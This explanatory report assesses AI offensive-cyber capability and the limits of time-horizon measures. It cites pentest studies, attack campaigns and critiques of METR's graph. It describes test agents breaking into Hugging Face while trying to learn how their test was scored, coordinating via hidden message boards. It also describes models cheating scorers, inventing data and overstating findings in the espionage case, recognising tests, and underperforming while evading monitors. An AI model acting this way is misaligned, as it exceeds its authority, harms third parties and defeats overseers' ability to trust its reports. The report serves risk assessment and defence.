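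Attack statistics can't easily show whether success on long tests translates into real attacks, because attacks can increase for other reasons. Suppose an attacker using a model breaks into 1% of the companies they target. If a price cut lets them target 1,000 companies instead of 100, intrusions rise from about one to about ten, even though the model can't complete longer tasks than before. New models also tend to have more security knowledge than old ones, so a rise in attacks after a release could have several causes. To separate them, analysts would need to know which models attackers used, how often they tried and how often they succeeded. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers and security analysts build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity.

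### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Ten security professionals and several AI agents searched a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines for weaknesses. The professionals had up to ten hours each. The researchers also built ARTEMIS, a scaffold for long runs that keeps notes and a task list, and periodically summarises its progress, clears the model's context and resumes. They scored every confirmed finding for technical difficulty and seriousness.

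| Scaffold | Model | Success on short hacking puzzles | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mix of older models | – | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | – | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |

On short puzzles, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS and in CyAgent, an existing scaffold for security tasks. On the live network, it scored 2.7 times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. A scaffold built for long tasks therefore seems to help on a real network, and short tests can miss that benefit.

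Running time is only part of the explanation, though. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and still outscored CyAgent, which stopped after just under two hours. ARTEMIS also had up to eight sub-agents working at once and a separate component that checked their findings.

The choice of model mattered too. The best AI result came from a version of ARTEMIS that combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it beat nine of the ten professionals. The version that ran on GPT-5 did worse over the same ten hours, even though GPT-5 was newer than all of those models and had the longest time horizon on METR's chart when it came out. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in security knowledge. Each version ran only once, so chance may have played a part, but the result is a reason not to infer skill at intrusion from a time horizon measured on software tasks.

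ARTEMIS's ten hours weren't one long task in METR's sense either. It tended to report a weakness and move on, whereas the best professionals used one weakness to get further into the network. On one system it reported minor flaws but missed a serious one that 80% of the professionals found. When the researchers later gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it seems to have had more trouble spotting flaws than exploiting them.

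ARTEMIS's main advantage was that it could follow up several leads at once, while one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never returned to it. The version that beat nine professionals cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional at $60. The GPT-5 version was cheaper, at about $18 an hour.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the experiment can't show whether an agent could have stayed on the network for ten hours against a team trying to remove it. The university fixed the flaws before the researchers published.

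### AISI's search of its own cloud

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar two-week exercise that AISI ran on a staging copy of its own research platform. Engineers use the copy for testing, and it had the same defences and monitoring as the real platform but no real users or data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

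One model found a five-step route, previously unknown to anyone at AISI, that let an ordinary user get into other users' work. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

The result supports AISI's cyber ranges in one respect, because the model had to combine several flaws in a system that nobody had designed as a test. It is weak evidence about endurance. AISI does not report how long the model ran or estimate how long a person would have needed, and the chain had only five steps, compared with 32 in The Last Ones. Low cost and skill at combining flaws explain the success better than endurance does.

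People still had to do much of the work. AISI also asked models to review the platform's source code, which took the least effort to set up but the most human time overall. Many of the flaws that the models rated as serious were minor or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers could tell which. An attacker could skip some of that sorting by trying each reported flaw, but would risk setting off more alarms.

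AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one identified some of their aggressive behaviour as abnormal. The exercise tested whether alarms went off, but not whether staff could have responded in time. AISI fixed the flaws and plans to repeat the exercise as models improve.

### From chatbots to agents

An experiment with people can test whether AI makes attackers more successful, which bears more directly on real harm. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run one between September 2025 and January 2026. In it, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI.

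AI access mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first questions in a chain, so the models seem to have helped them get started more than keep going. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI access had a model decline to answer, and 40% of that half had to ask again three or more times.

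RAND's researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People given eight hours and a chatbot had failed at the harder ones. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

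Comparing the two studies doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer horizons. Opus 4.6 was a better model with a much longer horizon than the 2025 models, but it also acted directly, whereas in the first study a novice had to understand each answer, carry it out and work out what to ask next. To separate these effects, RAND would have had to run the 2025 models as agents too. The challenges also took agents less than an hour, so they hardly tested multi-day work.

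The follow-up included no novices, so its conclusion about them is an inference from how little the researchers had to do. That inference is reasonable, although a beginner might not notice when a process has got stuck. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Real attackers could do the same on only partly repaired systems, but some of the agents' times and costs may be too low as a result.

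Neither study included active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need them, and point out that AI may also be helping network defenders.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attacks face defenders, which most tests lack, but investigators see only part of what happened and can't rerun the attack with a different model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

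Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the task.

The operation kept its context across sessions that spanned several days. Much of this continuity came from the attackers' software, which split the campaign into small tasks, tracked progress and combined results from different sessions. GPT-5, the leading model of the time, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's current suite. So a multi-day campaign was possible well before any model had a multi-day horizon, as long as people and software linked the smaller tasks.

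Speed and volume explain more of what Claude contributed. At its peak it made several requests a second, and it worked on several targets at once. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available tools. A state-backed group could presumably have hired people to do the same work, but it would have needed far more people, and they would have been slower.

Claude also made the kinds of errors that ruin long runs in tests. It overstated its findings, sometimes invented data, and claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That judgement is more than a year old and concerns much weaker models than today's.

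The operation's length helped the defenders, because its sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, and began developing ways to catch autonomous attacks earlier. Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the model involved and can see only how its own products are used.

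### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to try to find out how the test was scored.

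| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first of these agents start work |
| 8 July, late evening | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gains the ability to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent gains the ability to run its own code there |
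| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |

Endurance clearly mattered here. Many agents had budgets that let them run for days, and the agent that found the credentials made the next breakthrough 19 hours later. But the project could also outlast any one agent. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, which then organised hundreds of others.

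The number of agents mattered at least as much. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, so only a small fraction had to find the board for a large group to form. Once one agent could read Hugging Face's files, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. METR judges that, in its wider effort to cheat, the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For instance, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others information. A time horizon describes what one agent can do, so it would not measure what agents can do as a group.

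The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. They decided against just submitting these answers because they believed a scorer would check how they had obtained them, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An unchecked assumption like this only wasted the agent's own time in Zhao and colleagues' test runs, but at Hugging Face the agents persisted for days on a false belief and harmed a third party.

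OpenAI had already tried to stop this kind of activity. After an outage on 4 July, it investigated, worked to close a weakness that had given agents administrator access to the software store, and switched to a fresh copy, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted testing on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within about a day. Hugging Face's lockout on 13 July worked, but most of the agents had already stopped for reasons METR could not determine. OpenAI later deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents and restricted researchers' access to it.

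METR had no access to that model, so it could not measure the model's time horizon. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. METR warns that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The reported number of agents and order of events are probably more reliable than finer judgements about how well the agents worked together.

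### Sixty hours on a signature scheme

The clearest evidence that endurance matters comes from research rather than an intrusion. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a file. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

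Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, or about $1,700 an hour, so low cost can't explain the result. The agents reviewed existing research, worked through the mathematics, ran experiments and built a way to verify the attack. The one researcher supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

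Using several agents also helped here. One dismissed the central idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. The 60 hours are clock time, and nobody knows how long a specialist would have taken. The two years of review are not a good estimate of that, since the reviewers were presumably not working on HAWK full time.

A second project shows that a model's long effort may still depend on human encouragement. Anthropic asked the same model to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model at first responded that no improvement was possible. After a researcher pushed it to look for new ideas, it worked for days with only a few short prompts and found an improvement. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident the result was correct. The HAWK attack was much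 easier to check because they could run it. An attacker could check any method that visibly works or fails in the same way.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it on 28 July. The designers then withdrew the scheme from the US evaluation (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). The case shows that a model can sustain original security research for days. To use that ability for a break-in, an attacker would need a flaw in something people actually use.

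### The rise in attacks since September

If AI models' ability to complete longer tasks were already making real attacks much more successful, national statistics might eventually show it. For most of 2026, there was little sign of this. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. But experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws companies were discovering, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

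On 24 November, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine ready-made agent software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without such tools, the agents work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the agents exploit, and believes that standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

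Speed, cost and volume explain this pattern better than the ability to complete long tasks does. An agent that tries to break into thousands of systems is persistent in the everyday sense, but METR would count that as a short task repeated thousands of times. Incidents during security evaluations over the summer also fit this explanation. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

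The timing is consistent with endurance having contributed. If open-weight models still trailed closed ones by the four to seven months AISI had estimated, September's open models were about as capable as the closed models of February to May, when a model first completed one of AISI's ranges. But the spread of ready-made attack software would also explain the timing.

The size of the rise is also uncertain. Martin gives no count of attacks, and the NCSC describes the agents' activity as noisy and easy to detect. Defenders may therefore recognise a larger share of AI-assisted attacks than of quiet human ones. The NCSC warns that this could change if attackers' software becomes stealthier.

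The NCSC has since responded to a test result as well as to incidents. On 1 December, after AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. Both measures make it harder for fast, cheap agents to get in. They would do less to stop an agent that already has a foothold, as the models in AISI's test did at the start.

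## What do these measures miss about risk?

A time horizon can overstate a model's danger, because test tasks are tidier than real work. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker can retry and split a job into smaller parts. It measures only ability, not whether a model will do harm or whether anyone is there to stop it. Measured horizons also have statistical error, which is why Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

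### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are forgiving. They come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Few of them punish a single mistake, none involves another agent, and the environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors, such as the presence of other agents or a changing environment. The average task had about three of these factors, and none had more than eight. METR thinks writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

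Each factor that made a task messier lowered agents' success rate by about 8% compared with what the task's length predicted. Breaking into a guarded company's network would be messy, because defenders respond, the network changes, and one mistake can give the intruder away. Time horizons measured on METR's tasks therefore probably overstate how long a model could keep up an attack against people trying to stop it.

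Models improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. If that pattern has held, messiness delays an ability by months or years but doesn't prevent it. Models still fall short on the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026, but those tasks should eventually give a better idea of the delay.

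A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If that ratio still held, a model with a 27-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 16 to 40 minutes for operating a computer by sight. A harmful plan that required such work could fail early, even if the model could do all the programming.

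### Code that passes the tests but isn't usable

METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. Its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed 15 submissions in full, none was ready to use. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of those.

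These projects have unusually high standards, and METR's own staff did the judging. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted.

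METR does not treat this as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that open-source developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works. METR looked for this error in a small sample and found it on only one of 27 tasks. On these projects, at least, automatic scoring overstates agents' performance much more often than it understates it.

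How much code quality matters for safety depends on the threat. An intruder's code doesn't need documentation or a consistent style, so automatic scoring probably overstates a model's usefulness to a software company more than its ability to attack. Quality matters more for sabotage inside an AI developer, because a harmful change has to get past reviewers, and sloppy code would attract their attention.

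### The case against the METR graph

In January 2026, Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* called for abandoning the measure. No model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result. The low success rate must partly reflect the length of the tasks as well as their messiness, since the best of those models had a horizon of about an hour and success on short messy tasks had risen by about 40 points.

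Witkin also thinks the human completion times are too long. METR found its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, and some contractors worked outside their speciality. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. The fastest person got a bonus, but it may not have been enough to offset this. At $75 an hour, on a task that took people four hours on average, the bonus would be $300. If four contractors had equal chances of winning it, it would be worth $75 on average to each, and each could earn the same amount with certainty by taking an hour longer.

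The third complaint is that models may have seen the answers. Witkin found that 21 of the 35 HCAST task families available to check consisted of tasks that were public or had public solutions. METR later recalculated models' horizons without its public tasks, and most changed by only 5% to 10%, which suggests the problem is modest. But the recalculation may not have excluded private tasks whose answers are online.

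In a note from the same month, Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors and that real work needs more background knowledge. He adds that it is hard for METR to avoid overestimating real performance. Developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do.

Witkin and Kwa disagree about whether these errors distort the trend. Witkin argues that the errors affect some tasks more than others. Experts might finish the long tasks much faster but take about as long on the short ones, in which case growth would be slower than METR reports. Kwa replies that METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error of this kind would have little effect on the long-run doubling time.

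A rough calculation shows how far each is right. If METR overstated the length of its longest tasks fivefold but measured the short ones correctly, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would be 2.4 hours instead of 12.

| Starting point | Doubling time with a 12-hour horizon | Doubling time with a 2.4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 (2 seconds) | 5.8 months | 7.0 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (1 hour) | 3.3 months | 9.5 months |

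A fivefold error would barely change the long-run trend, but the recent acceleration would disappear. Kwa acknowledges this weakness and credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR has no human timings for most of its longer tasks. A fivefold error is an extreme assumption, though, and the growth METR has since measured on a different set of harder tasks makes the acceleration more likely to be real.

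Horizons grew more than 20,000-fold between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, and none of the errors Witkin describes comes close to that size. The graph should therefore change people's views at least somewhat, although a commenter who appears to be Witkin argues on Transformer, which published the essay, that it shouldn't change them at all.

Witkin's argument about individual horizons is better supported, because people who know the code can be many times as fast as METR's contractors. Better statistics can't show how well the tasks represent real work. Nguyen and Fithian assume the tasks are representative in their analysis.

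### Retries

The 50% threshold is poorly suited to some purposes. Kwa notes that companies need success rates of 98% or more before some jobs are worth automating. An attacker who can recognise successes and discard failures may need only a 5% success rate.

Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at breaking into a system. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be

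1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

In METR's data, a model's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail, so repeated attempts would help less than if each attempt were independent. If a model always gets into 20% of systems, never gets into 60%, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20%, its average success rate is 30%, but five attempts at each system would get it into only 39% of them.

A real attacker might gain more from retries than evaluations show. Evaluators usually repeat a task with the same model, scaffold and instructions, whereas an attacker can change all three so that the attempts don't fail for the same reason. But retries help much less when a failure alerts the target, or when the attacker can't easily tell whether an attempt worked.

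### Divided work

METR excludes tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces. That makes sense for measuring endurance, but projects that can be split this way can still be harmful.

At METR's average slope, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would have about a 3% chance of completing a project of 400 human hours in a single run. If the project could be split into 50 independent pieces of eight hours each, and somebody could check every piece, the agent would have about a 95% chance of completing all 50 with up to ten independent attempts at each.

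Clustering weakens this result too, because GPT-5 failed on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 pieces would remain undone, and a person or another model would have to do them or divide the work differently. Somebody also has to plan how to divide the work and combine the results. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign wrote software for this, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face organised themselves. METR's suite tests one agent at a time, so it measures neither arrangement.

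### Scores that reflect cheating or training

Models sometimes exploit the scorer instead of doing the task. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning found many such cases. In its study of open-source tasks, METR excluded runs in which agents found the original developer's solution online.

Evaluators try to prevent cheating by hiding the tests from the agent and fixing or removing tasks that are easy to cheat on. They also check for cheating afterwards. METR uses language models and keyword searches to check the records of runs, and its staff read some of the records themselves. Several reviewers then examine each suspicious run and decide whether to change its score.

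When a model cheats on a task, scoring the attempt as a failure may hide that it could have done the task honestly, while scoring it as a success credits it with work it didn't do. Cheating is also evidence about risk, because a model that finds an unintended way past a check has shown a skill that attackers need and has disregarded what its user wanted.

A developer can raise a model's horizon without cheating. *How to game the METR plot* observed that METR's original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Training a model on such contests could therefore have lengthened its measured horizon for software in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks, and the essay suggests this was because Anthropic was cautious about teaching it hacking skills. If so, a safety decision lowered METR's figure for that model.

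### Models that know they are being tested

AI systems can typically tell when someone is testing them, and METR reports that they behave better when they can. This mainly undermines tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do when it has the chance to cause harm. A model that never sabotages its work in a test may have recognised the test. Ability scores will also be too low if a model deliberately underperforms.

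METR is exploring several remedies:

- Evaluators could build highly realistic simulations, though METR doubts that this will always be feasible.
- They could use probes, which read a model's internal activity, to detect whether it is thinking about being tested.
- They could monitor its written reasoning for the same signs.
- Developers could track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

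METR reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and gave OpenAI a checklist of questions. The answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

Reading a model's reasoning may be a weaker safeguard now. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without OpenAI's monitors noticing, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. These results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. So there is no sign that Astra hides its abilities without being told to, but finding nothing suspicious in its reasoning is weaker evidence than it was for GPT-5.

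Underperformance can only make a score too low, so it casts no doubt on a success like Astra's on AISI's Zero Energy network. But it weakens any argument that a model is safe because its time horizon is short.

### Two models with the same horizon

How much harm a model does depends on more than its ability. Suppose two models have 27-hour horizons, and criminals using either one can break into 2% of the companies they target when no safeguards block the attempt. A developer sells access to Model A, and its refusals and misuse filters stop 95% of criminal attempts. Anyone can download Model B, and criminals have removed its refusals. If criminals made 1,000 attempts with each model, they would break into one company with Model A and 20 with Model B.

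The gap widens if Model B also costs a tenth as much to run, because the same budget then pays for 10,000 attempts and 200 break-ins. Active defenders would lower both totals, but neither METR's tasks nor AISI's ranges include any.

For sabotage, the ranking could be reversed. Suppose Model A's developer uses it to write training code and run safety tests, while nobody gives Model B access to anything important. Model A then has far more opportunity to do lasting damage, and the risk depends mainly on whether it is willing to, which a time horizon does not measure.

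OpenAI's recent models show that a model can become more able to cause harm while becoming less willing to. GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that it is also better at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals). In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools.

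These are OpenAI's own measurements, and Astra may have recognised some of the tests. The number of incidents can also rise even if the rate of misbehaviour falls. If customers gave Astra three times as much work as Sol, half the rate would still produce one and a half times as many incidents.

### What other measures add

The main alternatives to time horizons for tracking AI capabilities fill some of the gaps above, but each has gaps of its own.

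| Measure | What it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | A unit that people understand | Messy work, teamwork, willingness and safeguards |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks on one scale | Any link to hours or to a particular harm |
| Trials with human users | The combined effect of a person and an AI | Speed, and increasingly a fair comparison group |
| Investigation inside a developer | Unreleased models and real use | Evidence that outsiders can check |

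#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI works somewhat like the scoring of a standardised exam. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same results. Nobody has to time people on the tasks, so Epoch can combine many benchmarks and keep measuring after some saturate.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index score is hard to interpret. A reader can picture a 12-hour task, but a gain of five points on the index doesn't correspond to any amount of work. The index is more useful for comparing rates of progress, and Mowshowitz cites it as part of the evidence that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. But it still has the limits of the benchmarks it includes, and Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

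#### Measured help to users

A controlled trial can show whether AI helps people, which a horizon can't. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, even though many of their tasks took about an hour and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon. Unusable code of the kind found in METR's review probably explains part of the slowdown, because somebody has to find and fix the faults. Kwa writes that to convert a horizon into a speedup, researchers would need to know how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

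METR's newer data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but METR now considers this type of trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it, so the trial missed some of the work where AI helps most. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes their time harder to measure. If someone finishes three tasks side by side in two hours, timing each task separately gives a total of six hours instead of two.

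Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper but less trustworthy. METR gave little weight to the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

#### Investigation inside developers

Investigators inside a company can examine models before release, see what access the company gives them, and study incidents that no benchmark would reproduce. But they depend on the company's cooperation and may not be able to publish what they learn. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR's assessment of the company includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see what kinds of evidence are missing, but they can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusions.
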